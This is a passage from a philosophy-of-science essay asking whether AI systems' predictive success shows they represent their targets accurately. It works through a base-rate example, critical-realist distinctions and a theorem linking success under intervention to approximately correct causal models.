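Many scientific realists argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Some philosophers have extended this *no-miracles argument* to AI. They argue that if a network predicts the structure of proteins or next week's weather very well, it probably represents proteins or the weather accurately.

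The argument relies on two premises: accurate systems usually succeed, and inaccurate ones rarely do. These premises don't establish that most successful systems are accurate, because if almost all systems were inaccurate, most of the successful ones might have succeeded by luck. One way to estimate how many systems are accurate is to look at how many succeed. Suppose accurate systems succeed 90% of the time, inaccurate ones succeed 10% of the time, and half of all systems succeed. Then half of all systems are accurate, as are 90% of the successful ones. But if inaccurate systems succeed 40% of the time and the other two figures stay the same, only a fifth of all systems are accurate, and only 36% of the successful ones.

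It therefore matters how often inaccurate systems succeed, which depends on what they are supposed to be accurate about. Predictive success can be very weak evidence about which mechanisms are at work. The lender's f predicts equally well in both worlds, so its success is no evidence for one over the other. Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly but showed no sign of having learned Newton's laws, and Liu and colleagues' Keplerian network predicted better than their Newtonian one.

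Defenders can reply that a system only has to be accurate about the target of its task. The transformer was right about where the planets would be, and the Keplerian network was right about the shape of their orbits. This reply makes the argument much more plausible but weakens its conclusion. In Bhaskar's terms, the argument now supports the claim that the system is accurate about the actual, meaning the pattern of events, but doesn't show whether the system has captured the mechanisms that produce that pattern.

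*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) weakens the argument in another way, by concluding only that successful systems contain *quasi-representations*, which would count as representations if they were about something. The paper uses GraphCast, an AI system that forecasts global weather, to show how these might account for accurate predictions. This version is easier to defend than an earlier one based on full representations, but because anti-realists can accept it too, it doesn't give a critical realist much support.

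Success under intervention is far better evidence that a system has learned causal structure. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that, apart from the rare exceptions, an agent can achieve low regret under every local intervention only if its decisions encode an approximately correct causal model. For this kind of success, then, one can prove the premise that inaccurate systems rarely succeed. Success under intervention also suits Bhaskar's argument from experiment, which relied on mechanisms continuing to operate when conditions change.

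But somebody has to show that the system succeeds under interventions. The lender could top up a random sample of accounts and compare later repayments with the scores. If savings cause repayment, f will still predict correctly on average. In the lender's actual world, where they don't, f will overestimate repayment by the full amount of each top-up. Either way, the lender learns which world it is in from the experiment and could not have learned it from f.
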